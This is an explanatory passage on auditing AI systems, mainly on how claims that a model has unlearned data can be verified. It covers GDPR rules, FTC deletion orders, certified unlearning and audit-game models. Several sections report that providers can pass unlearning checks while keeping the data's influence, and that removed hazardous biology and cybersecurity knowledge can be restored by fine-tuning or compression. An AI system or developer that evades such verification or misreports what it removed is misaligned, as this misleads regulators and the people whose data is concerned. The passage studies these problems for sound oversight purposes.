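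Access to documents can also change how an auditor interprets a number. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

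Readers have to take more of an assessment like METR's on trust, because they cannot repeat it the way anyone with an account can repeat a paired-CV test in an afternoon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

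### Which claims outputs can settle

A model's outputs can refute a claim about it more easily than they can support one. One working recipe for a nerve agent disproves "the model cannot help with chemical weapons", whereas 10,000 refusals might only mean that the auditor used the wrong prompts. However, a large enough sample of realistic inputs can support or refute a claim about how often a model does something.

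| Claim | Can outputs refute it? | Can outputs support it? | What else an auditor may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking does not disadvantage older applicants | Yes, with paired CVs | Yes, within a stated margin and for the kinds of CV tested | Real applications, to choose realistic CVs |
| The system fails in fewer than 0.1% of uses | Yes | Yes, with about 3,000 clean and representative tests | Usage data, to check that the tests are representative |
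| High scorers make good nurses | Not without job records | Not without job records | The hospital's personnel data |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Yes, with one clear success | Only weakly | Versions without safeguards, and often the weights |
| The model has no hidden objective | Sometimes | Only weakly | Weights and training data |
| Customers get the version that the provider assessed | Sometimes, by comparing answers | Partly, if a trusted copy exists | Server records or certified hardware |
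| The developer has removed certain data from the model | Sometimes, for instance by membership inference, which guesses whether an example was in the training data | Only weakly | Training records and weights |
| The provider monitors its system properly | Only if a fault that it should have noticed is visible | No | Documents, logs and interviews |

Regulators should therefore decide which claim to check before they choose what access to require. A market surveillance authority that wants to know about the age gap should measure it directly. For hiring software, the EU AI Act sensibly has an authority test the product first and demand source code only if other checks are not enough.

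The same order would work badly for a claim about dangerous abilities, because an evaluator might spend most of its time collecting the model's refusals before it had grounds to ask for more access. Regulation 2026/1755 fits such claims better because it lets the Commission request a model's weights at the start of an evaluation.

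## Why claims that a model has forgotten something need checking

The developer of the CV-screening software says it has removed people's personal data from its language model at their request. But a model that declines to discuss someone may still contain information about them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, or so that it lacks certain knowledge. People use the term for three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

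### Three claims with one name

Suppose a nurse blogged about her back injury, and a developer used the blog to train its model. She asks for deletion, and the developer replies that the model has forgotten her. This could mean that the blog no longer influences the model, which is true if training without the blog could have produced the same model. Even then, the model might still mention her injury if a local newspaper had reported it.

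The publisher of a nursing textbook, by contrast, wants to know whether the model can reproduce the book's text. The claim that it cannot is true if no realistic prompt or attack extracts the text, even if the book still influences the model's advice on wound care.

The third claim is that the model has lost dangerous knowledge, such as how to culture a lethal virus. This is true only if the model cannot usefully help someone who rephrases the question or trains it further. It doesn't matter where the knowledge came from, so removing one paper achieves little if ten others explain the same method.

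| Suppose a test shows that | It could still be true that |
|---|---|
| The nurse's blog no longer influences the model | The model knows about her injury from a newspaper |
| The model cannot recite the textbook | The textbook still influences its answers, and it can give the same instructions in other words |
| The model cannot help anyone culture the virus | It can recite a patient's details from a paper about the virus |

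The claims sometimes overlap. If a developer deletes every copy of a long text and trains a new model, the new model almost certainly won't be able to recite it. But the developer has to find every copy, including quotations and near-duplicates. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), which used datasets built to contain similar examples, found that existing unlearning methods conflict with the original definition of unlearning.

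### Why the developer's word is weak evidence

Unlike a database, a trained model has no separate record of the nurse to look up. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned an expert report on the problem, *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025). It explains that a model learns in many small steps, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. This makes it very hard to work out what the nurse's blog contributed.

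According to Shrishak, retraining a model without the data is effective but very expensive for large models. Cheaper methods adjust the trained model to reduce the data's estimated influence, but they lack strong guarantees.

Developers also have a commercial reason to unlearn less thoroughly than they promise. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, point out that unlearning tends to make a model less accurate, and that users cannot tell whether the developer has done it. In their mathematical model, the loss of performance at a given level of thoroughness grows with the square of the share of data removed. Removing 2% of the data therefore reduces performance four times as much as removing 1%, and the incentive to be less thorough grows as requests accumulate. They also find that an auditor could sometimes inspect less as requests increase, because careless unlearning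 becomes easier to detect.

The formula relies on mathematical assumptions that large language models don't meet, so the factor of four is only illustrative. But a developer with thousands of requests plausibly has more to gain from careless work than one with ten.

A provider could also publish only the favourable results of its unlearning tests, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. They cite research in which a model passed one such test and failed another.

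### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims, so the nurse's request would not automatically succeed.

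Many organisations find erasure difficult even with ordinary records. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), some organisations had only partly masked data they should have deleted or made anonymous. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about data in back-ups. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify such erasure and be able to demonstrate it. The Dutch authority had earlier fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests.

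Article 17 has no special rule for AI models. If the developer's training files contain the nurse's data, the developer may have to delete that data. Whether it must also change the model depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

### When a model contains personal data

The Irish data protection authority put this question to the EDPB in 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data never is. Any other model is anonymous only if it meets two conditions for every person whose data the developer used:

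- The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, even by accident, is also insignificant.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access.

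The EDPB's test concerns what people can get out of a model, so it is closer to the textbook publisher's concern than to the claim that the blog has no influence. If the blog slightly improved the model's grammar but nobody could recover anything about the nurse, the model might be anonymous. A developer that promises to remove all influence therefore promises more than the test requires. The test still overlaps with the claim about influence, because the EDPB's list of relevant attacks includes membership inference. For a model trained on a pain clinic's records, correctly guessing that someone's record was in the training data could itself reveal that the person was a patient.

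Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. If a model is anonymous and its use involves no other personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB warns that "a mere assertion of anonymity" is not enough. Authorities should ask who tested the model, when, how and with what results. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. The EDPB does not require outside testers, and it accepts internal as well as external audits of the documents.

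If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model, such as the CV-screening vendor, to assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance by checking the sources of the data and any findings by courts or authorities. The depth of this assessment depends on the risk. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor will have to state in its declaration of conformity that its system complies with data protection law, but authorities need not treat that statement as conclusive.

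The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) update its criteria for anonymity. Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If any criterion fails, the organisation needs a further analysis. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, so a vendor that can only send prompts might be in a different position from a developer that holds the weights. The draft does not cover laws that require erasure of the original data, so it does not settle what the developer owes the nurse.

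### Orders to delete the whole model

US regulators have dealt with unlawfully obtained data more bluntly. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC ordered it to delete three things:

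- the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts
- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent
- the models and algorithms that it had developed with users' photos or videos

Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in sworn written statements. The FTC's order did not require an outside technical test.

Later orders were similar. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms built with them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

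When a company deletes a model, the FTC only needs to know whether every copy is gone, not how much influence the data still has, and a false sworn statement could lead to prosecution. But deleting a language model because of a few hundred blogs would be drastic if thousands of businesses rent it. The developer would probably offer to make the model unlearn the blogs instead, and a regulator that accepted the offer would need a way to check the result.

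### Chatbots before courts and regulators

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority about ChatGPT, which had falsely said that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. A tester who typed in the man's name would have found nothing wrong, but that test could not show whether the model still held the information.

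Two courts reached different conclusions about protected works in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for music, against OpenAI. It held that both the song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters and the lyrics in the chatbot's answers were copies under German copyright law. Under that reasoning, blocking the answers would leave an unlawful copy in the model.

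In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image-generating model was not an "infringing copy" under UK law, because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. The German case involved different law and evidence, and both were first-instance judgments. In Germany, a developer that sells in both countries could still need evidence about its model's weights that it might not need in the UK.

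### How a duty to test unlearning can arise

The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice neither require companies to use machine unlearning nor set a test for it, but some of their provisions come close. In its Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests red-teaming to see whether a model reveals training data or is vulnerable to membership inference. Companies that sign the Code's copyright chapter commit to safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content.

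The demand for testing unlearning arises indirectly. If a company relies on unlearning to reduce a risk, unlearning becomes a risk control, and the company has to test it, document the result and monitor whether it still works, as with any other control.

| Rule | What it means for a company that relies on unlearning | How firm the inference is |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | It must be able to demonstrate that it complies | Firm, though it may do the testing itself |
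| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | It must test the system against thresholds that it set beforehand, document the results and monitor the system after the sale | Firm if its own risk file lists unlearning as a safeguard, but for hiring software only from December 2027 |
| Code of Practice | Its safety measures must withstand attempts to defeat them, for example by training the model further | Firm for signatories that use unlearning against a systemic risk such as biological weapons, weaker for individual erasure requests |
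| ISO/IEC 42001 | It must define how it verifies and validates its system, and follow that procedure | Firm, but it chooses the method |
| NIST framework | It should regularly assess whether its controls work, with help from people covered by MEASURE 1.3 | A recommendation only |

The most explicit text so far is a draft on collecting training data from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) calls for regular checks that a developer's measures are effective. This passage concerns sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer collects unintentionally. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the wording may change.

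None of these rules sets a general requirement for an independent evaluator to test every unlearning claim. The CV-screening vendor probably doesn't have to test whether the developer's model has forgotten the nurse either, because Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The vendor can't change the developer's weights, but it can ask the developer for evidence and record the answer.

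### Can filters or retraining make unlearning unnecessary?

A developer could avoid the word "unlearning" and instead delete the blog from its training files, block answers about the nurse with an output filter, and leave the blog out when it trains its next model. The EDPB's draft on web scraping gives this approach some support. The EDPB concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model, and for sensitive data it recommends output filters now. It treats unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if the technology can one day guarantee deletion. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's candour but objects that its requirements do not always reflect these technical limits.

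This is a good argument against a general duty to unlearn. It is less convincing as an argument that filters satisfy every erasure request, because the passage on filters concerns sensitive data that a developer collected by accident. The EDPB also noted in its 2024 opinion that limiting a model's outputs may not reduce the risk of someone extracting data directly from the model. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter. To recognise the nurse's details, the filter may also need to keep some of the data she asked the developer to delete.

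Retraining is a better answer, because a model trained from scratch without the blog has never learned from it. Shrishak describes a method that requires less retraining. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate component on each, and later retrains only the component that used the blog. But the developer has to set this up before the original training, so it does not help with an existing model built in the usual way. Waiting for the next model may also take too long, since Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay".

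Filters and retraining still need checking, but the evidence is different. An auditor can test a filter with prompts about the nurse, including misspellings of her name. For a retrained model, the auditor needs the list of training files and proof that the developer used that list. The developer could help by stating exactly what it did. An auditor with access to the training records could check a statement like "we left these 312 blogs out of the model we trained in March" far more easily than a promise that the model has forgotten 312 people.

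## Testing an unlearning claim

The developer of the language model tells the nurse that her blog no longer influences the model. Before an auditor can test this claim, someone has to define "influence" so that a measurement could disprove the claim. Researchers have adapted a definition from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. The resulting test is rigorous but needs far more access than the nurse or the CV-screening vendor has.

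### Certified unlearning

The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, in this case the blog. Suppose the developer trained a thousand models without the blog, all slightly different because training is partly random, then trained another thousand with the blog and made each one unlearn it. The unlearning is perfect if nobody who examines a single model can tell which group it came from.

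Certified unlearning allows a small difference between the groups. Let *U* be a model that the developer trained on everything and then made to unlearn the forget set, and let *R* be a model trained without the forget set. The unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every collection *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*R* is in *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *U* and *R* swapped. Whatever property an examiner looks for, unlearned models may have it at most e^ε times as often as models that never saw the data, plus a small allowance δ. Perfect unlearning has ε = 0 and δ = 0. With ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, which is a strong promise. With ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a promise at all. Developers of these methods usually choose a tiny δ, such as one in a billion.

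"Certified" here refers to a mathematical proof that the inequality holds for a method under stated conditions, not to approval by a certification body. The definition covers only the claim about influence, not what the model may have learned from other sources.

### What a membership test can refute

A simple membership inference test measures the probability the model assigns to the nurse's exact sentences, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the tester infers that the model was trained on the blog.

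Now let *S* be all the models for which the tester would answer "yes". Pr[*U* is in *S*] is then the true-positive rate, the share of unlearned models that the test flags. Pr[*R* is in *S*] is the false-positive rate, the share of flagged models among those that never saw the blog. Putting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The definition holds for every *S*, so this limit applies to every possible membership test, however clever.

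| Claimed ε, with δ = 0 | Highest true-positive rate allowed at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |

Suppose the developer claims an ε of 0.5, and the auditor's test flags 40% of the unlearned models and 5% of the others. The ratio is 8, so ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1, and the claim is false.

That calculation ignores sampling error. If the auditor tested 100 models of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 30% and 11%. The ratio would then be about 2.7 and ε at least 1.0, which still refutes the claim. With ten models of each kind, the auditor could conclude very little.

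These rates refer to repeated runs of training and unlearning, so questioning one model 100 times can't replace those runs. A membership test that flags few models doesn't prove the developer's claim, because a better test might succeed. An unsuccessful test therefore gives no upper bound, unlike a clean record in ordinary tests.

### An audit that reruns the training

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, developed an audit that produces a lower bound on ε. The auditor must be able to run the developer's training and unlearning programs as often as necessary, and also knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. In a small version with six batches of data, the audit works like this:

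1. The auditor picks three of the six batches at random.
2. The auditor trains a model on the rest of the training data plus these three batches, then runs the unlearning method to remove the three. The model has never seen the other three.
3. From the finished model's confidence on examples in each batch, the auditor guesses which three it saw and unlearned. Practice runs show beforehand what scores to expect. When there are many small batches, the auditor can skip the doubtful ones.
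4. The auditor counts the correct guesses, which gives the overlap score. Someone with no information would get three out of six on average.
5. The auditor repeats this with new random choices and averages the scores.
6. The auditor calculates how large ε must be to explain an average that high, with 95% confidence.

The last step uses the definition. Two unlearned models with different forget sets can each differ by ε from the same retrained model, so they can differ by 2ε from each other. There are 20 ways to choose three batches from six. If the claimed ε is true and δ is 0, the auditor's chance of identifying the right choice is at most

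e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

The auditor should be right in at most 5% of runs if unlearning is perfect, and in at most 12.5% if ε is 0.5. An auditor who is right in 50 of 100 runs has therefore clearly refuted a claim that ε is 0.5.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in 100 classes, with 10% of the training pictures as candidates for forgetting. They also applied it to a small text model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles, 33 of which were candidates. Several of the unlearning methods were heuristics, which seem to work but have no proof for models like these. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three of them.

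| Unlearning method | Pictures, random forget set | Pictures, forget set mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Train in reverse on the forget set, then train on the rest | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Estimate the change in the weights mathematically, then add noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

An ε of 80 allows a factor with 35 digits, so these methods gave essentially no guarantee on the pictures. Reverse training had a low figure on Shakespeare but did very badly on the pictures, so a developer that tests its unlearning on one kind of data should not assume the result holds for another. The result can also depend on settings. For a method that alternates forward and reverse training, the bound on pictures from separate classes rose from 0 to 66 as the reverse steps became less frequent.

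The method with a bound of 142.5 has a proven guarantee for models with a convex loss, which roughly means that training has one lowest point to find. Neural networks do not meet this condition. A company could therefore cite the theorem in good faith and be wrong about its own model, and an audit like this could reveal the mistake.

Two methods with proofs that do cover neural networks performed much better. Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds noise during unlearning. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier stage of training, continues without the forget set and adds noise at the end. The bounds for both were very small and did not contradict their guarantees.

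For model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even when the claimed ε was 100,000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the audit used only six batches and 100 runs, and an auditor who guessed perfectly every time would get a bound of only about 3.2. The audit could not have refuted a claim of 5, let alone 100,000. The audit of the heuristic methods on pictures used 4,500 batches of one picture each, so it could produce much higher bounds. The gap between the two groups is probably real, but the published figures don't measure its size.

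The audit also gave low bounds for two simple methods that are easier to analyse mathematically. Each had a certified ε of 5, but the best bounds were about 1.5 and 0.3. A developer may therefore pass because it unlearned well, or because the audit was too weak to detect that it hadn't.

The bounds also assume that δ is zero. Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate that even a δ of one in ten billion would make the bound useless with the settings they used for heuristic methods on images. A developer whose guarantee includes a small δ could object that the auditor tested a stricter guarantee than the one the developer gave.

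The greatest practical obstacle is that these audits require rerunning training many times. The audits of heuristic methods took 50 practice runs and 10 scored ones. For model clipping, the auditor needed 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible choices and then 100 scored runs, or about 1,100 for one setting. Repeated training runs are feasible for a small image classifier, but nobody will train a leading language model 60 times to check a deletion. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model cannot run the audit at all. A developer could audit its unlearning method on a much smaller model, but would have to show that the result also holds for the large one.

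### Other checks and the access they need

Other methods avoid repeated training, but they need different kinds of access and support different conclusions.

| Method | What the checker needs | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test on one model | Black-box access, preferably with the model's probabilities | This test cannot tell the forget set from unseen data |
| Planted marker | Marked data in the training set, then usually black-box access | The model no longer reacts to the marker |
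| Comparison before and after | Both versions of the model, sometimes with their internal computations | The model changed in a way specific to the forget set |
| Replay of the training record | Training data, saved versions of the model and computing power | The recorded steps produce this model without using the forget set |
| Trusted hardware or cryptographic proof | A system that the developer built to produce such evidence | The developer ran the stated procedure |

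#### Planted markers

A data owner can plant a marker by changing the data slightly before training, so that a model trained on it behaves recognisably. In WaterDrum, a version for language models described by Xue and colleagues, the owner uses a private key to hide a watermark in the text, and traces of it appear in the output of a model trained on that text. If the developer really unlearns the text, the traces should disappear. A newspaper publisher could mark its whole archive this way. The nurse would have had to mark her blog before the developer collected it, which few bloggers would think to do.

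#### Replaying the training record

The developer saves its model at many points during retraining and records the data used for each step. The auditor repeats the steps and checks that they produce the same model and never use the blog. This replay seems much harder to fake than an answer to a prompt.

But *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass both marker tests and replay checks while keeping much of the data's influence. This is possible because different examples can change a model in almost the same way. A genuine record of training without the blog is therefore not conclusive proof that the blog's influence is gone. A replay is still useful for an honest developer that wants to find its own mistakes.

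#### Comparing the model before and after

Output-based checks have a similar weakness because the provider under audit controls the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026), image classifiers that had unlearned nothing internally passed such checks about 97% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal computations before and after unlearning. Any update changes these computations a little, so the checker also measures the change for similar examples that the provider was supposed to keep. The examples it was supposed to forget must stand out from the kept ones on at least two of four measures, such as whether an example still has the same neighbours in the model's internal representation. The method was correct 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class of pictures, and 94.9% when it covered individual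 pictures.

These are good results, but the checker needs both versions of the model and a trustworthy way to observe their computations. Zhou and colleagues assume that the observations come from the submitted model, and they do not check whether the provider deploys that model to customers. A privacy regulator could perhaps insist on these conditions, but the nurse could not.

#### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

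A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to training and unlearning. The developer first commits to a particular dataset and model in a way that makes later changes detectable, then proves that it carried out the training steps on them. The system is also meant to resist forged unlearning. A less computationally demanding option is to run the unlearning program inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement about the program it has loaded.

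*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compares these options for models that several organisations, such as hospitals, train together without pooling their data. Proofs give strong assurance but are large and slow to produce, especially for large models. The protected areas of most current processors have too little memory for such models.

Nguyen and colleagues also separate correctness, meaning that the developer followed the stated procedure, from completeness, meaning that the data's influence is gone. A perfect cryptographic proof that a developer trained its model in reverse on the forget set would show correctness but not completeness, and reverse training is one of the methods that did so badly on CIFAR-100. A proof of this kind is much more valuable if the procedure is full retraining.

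Some designs build the evidence into the model from the start. In *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains a model with a set of hidden keys, each of which makes it ignore certain data. An authority that holds the developer's private matrices can later confirm which key is active. This check identifies the model's configuration, but doesn't independently measure what the model has forgotten. The paper's tests also used only small image sets.

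### Whether removed knowledge comes back

An auditor could compare a large language model with a fully retrained one, but retraining costs too much. Xue and colleagues conclude that checks on these models mostly rely on behaviour, without a reliable reference for how a model should behave after successful unlearning. Researchers have therefore tested unlearning by trying to recover the removed knowledge.

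An auditor can test an unlearning claim by training the model a little more. If this restores the knowledge, the unlearning may only have hidden it. But any model can learn a subject from scratch, so the auditor needs a comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts recovery as evidence of hidden knowledge only if the unlearned model learns consistently faster than a model that never saw the data, with the same amount of training.

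*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports an attempt to recover unlearned knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The unlearned material was hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. A modest amount of further training raised accuracy on it by 27 percentage points in a model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal response to the material it is meant to forget. The gain was 30 points for a newer variant of RMU. An auditor who measured only recovery would have given the best marks to some other models, which regained little only because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they no longer worked properly.

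Training on data other than the removed text can also restore the removed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples restored it fully, while unrelated examples did not. Training on biology also restored some of the removed knowledge about computer security. Even methods that score very well before the attack are vulnerable. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained quality in one test, but it was also vulnerable when the researchers trained the model on the forget set again.

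Compression can also undo unlearning unintentionally. People often shrink a downloaded model by rounding its weights to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible levels for each weight within a group. Unlearning tends to change weights only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. *FIT to Forget* (2026) gives the example of a weight that is about 2.41 after unlearning and 2.29 after rounding. If the original weight also rounds to 2.29, the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

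How much removed knowledge returns depends on the method and the data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method with 4-bit compression on news articles and books. On news, compression raised the score for reciting the removed text from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for answering questions about it from 19.4 to 28.8. On books, the recitation score hardly changed and the question score fell from 30.9 to 25.5, so an auditor who tested only books would have missed the increase.

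More encouraging evidence comes from *RepSelect* (2026), which describes a method for removing hazardous biology knowledge from the same Llama model. Compressing the model or training it further on harmless documents raised the probability of the correct answers by at most 0.1 points. For every method in the comparison, training directly on hazardous material was at least as effective as any other attack. Unlearning can therefore survive ordinary use, but this does not establish that it can withstand a determined expert.

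How serious this is depends partly on who has the weights. A customer who can only send prompts cannot compress the model, and can train it further only if the developer sells that service. For a downloadable model, a claim that dangerous knowledge is gone means little unless someone has tested the model after both compression and further training. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues more generally for white-box access, because a model can pass checks on its answers while still containing information about the removed data.

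#### Evidence from the developer

The developer has the model from before and after unlearning, so it could publish a comparison itself. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes measuring how much the probability the model assigns to each text has fallen since unlearning. A large drop for the nurse's blog and almost none for texts the developer kept would be some evidence that the developer treated the blog differently.

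They tested eleven unlearning methods for language models on four criteria: forgetting the requested data, keeping other abilities, not revealing which data the developer removed, and producing this kind of evidence. None met all four. Eight produced clear evidence, but only one kept the model's other abilities well enough, and that one revealed too much about what it had removed. The last two criteria conflict, because an unusual gap where the nurse's blog should be might reassure her but could also let a stranger infer that she had asked for deletion.

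The proposed solution first trains the model so that the gap appears, then hides the gap from users. To hide it, the original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns too low a probability. This improved the scores on average, but the developer would still be using the model that had learned from the blog. The approach may keep the blog out of the answers, and a developer could honestly advertise it as a filter, but it would not justify a claim that the blog no longer influences the system. An auditor should also be reluctant to rely on this evidence alone, because the developer trains the model to produce it.

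### How many tests, and whether to announce them

Even with a good test, a regulator has to decide how often to use it. Lin and colleagues treat this as a game between a developer and an auditor. The developer chooses ε, where a larger value means less thorough unlearning and a more accurate model, but also a higher risk of a fine. The auditor chooses the number of tests, pays for each one and collects the fine if the developer fails.

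If the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, its best choice is

number of tests = (1/ε) × ln(fine × ε / cost of one test)

If the fine were 20 times the cost of a test, the auditor would run about three tests against a developer with an ε of 1. It would run none against a developer with an ε of 0.05 or less, because the expected fines would not cover the cost of a test. Larger fines make the developer unlearn more thoroughly, but each increase has less effect than the one before.

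The auditor does better in this game if it announces the number of tests in advance. The developer then adjusts its unlearning to a known risk, and the auditor can avoid running more tests than it needs. In simulations, announcing the number raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the developer's by up to 41%. The test questions can stay secret, so the developer cannot prepare its model for them.

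A result that is better for the auditor may be worse for the nurse. The auditor's payoff rises with the thoroughness of unlearning and the income from fines, and falls with the cost of testing. If the auditor gives enough weight to fines and testing costs, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the developer unlearns less thoroughly. The auditor and the developer both gain, but more of the nurse's data stays in the model.

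#### The cost of zero tolerance

In the game, a developer fails overall if it fails any single test, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If each test wrongly flags a compliant developer 5% of the time, the chance of passing 20 independent tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The auditor would therefore wrongly fail the developer 64% of the time.

A developer with an ε of 0.5 would fail at most 82% of the time under the same rule, because certified unlearning limits each test's chance of flagging the developer to 8.2%. One such audit would hardly help the auditor tell the two developers apart.

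A higher threshold works better. If the auditor fails a developer only if at least four of the 20 tests flag it, a compliant developer fails less than 2% of the time. A developer that each test flags 40% of the time fails in more than 98% of audits. But this rule would catch the developer with an ε of 0.5 at most 8% of the time. To detect small shortfalls, the auditor needs many more tests or a better test.

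#### Doubtful assumptions

These calculations, like the game itself, assume that the tests are independent. Twenty membership tests on one model are unlikely to be independent, since they examine the same weights and often rely on the same signal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. If the tests always agreed, 20 of them would provide no more evidence than one, and a compliant developer would fail 5% of the time instead of 64%. The real figure is probably in between, and an auditor should measure it on models known not to have been trained on the data.

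The game also gives the auditor an unrealistically good test. Lin and colleagues calculate the chance of detection from only one of the two limits the definition places on a test. With 5% false alarms, their formula overstates that chance for any ε below about 2.9. At an ε of 0.5, for example, it gives each test a 42% chance of catching the developer, although the other limit allows only 8.2%. The game therefore overstates how well audits work when unlearning is fairly thorough, which is where a regulator would most need help.

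Other assumptions are easier to defend in a first model but would matter in practice. The auditor is assumed to know how much accuracy the developer loses by unlearning, which a real developer would probably keep secret. The simulations used a model with 7,850 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Every detected violation is also assumed to lead to a fine, but Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in one.

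Treating fines as the auditor's income deserves the most suspicion. An auditor that keeps the fines has little reason to give up the zero-tolerance rule, because under that rule compliant developers who fail by chance also pay.

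## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most AI auditors have a reason to find too few faults, because the company they examine chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. The CV-screening vendor, for example, could ask three honest consultancies how they would measure the age gap, then hire the one whose method gives the smallest figure. An auditor that keeps the fines it imposes has the opposite incentive, to find too many faults.

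Some people think professional standards are enough to keep a hired auditor honest. Certifiers must be impartial, accreditation bodies check them (now against ISO/IEC 42006), and an auditor that signs a false report risks its accreditation, its other clients and a lawsuit. A company that picks its own auditor can also find one that understands the product. Others think the wish to be hired again is stronger than any code of conduct, so someone other than the audited company must choose and pay the auditor.

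They disagree partly about whether auditors would report differently if their clients could not dismiss them. Economists have tested this at factories in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The High Court created the scheme with safeguards. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can disqualify those that file false reports. An audit firm may examine the same plant for at most three years in a row.

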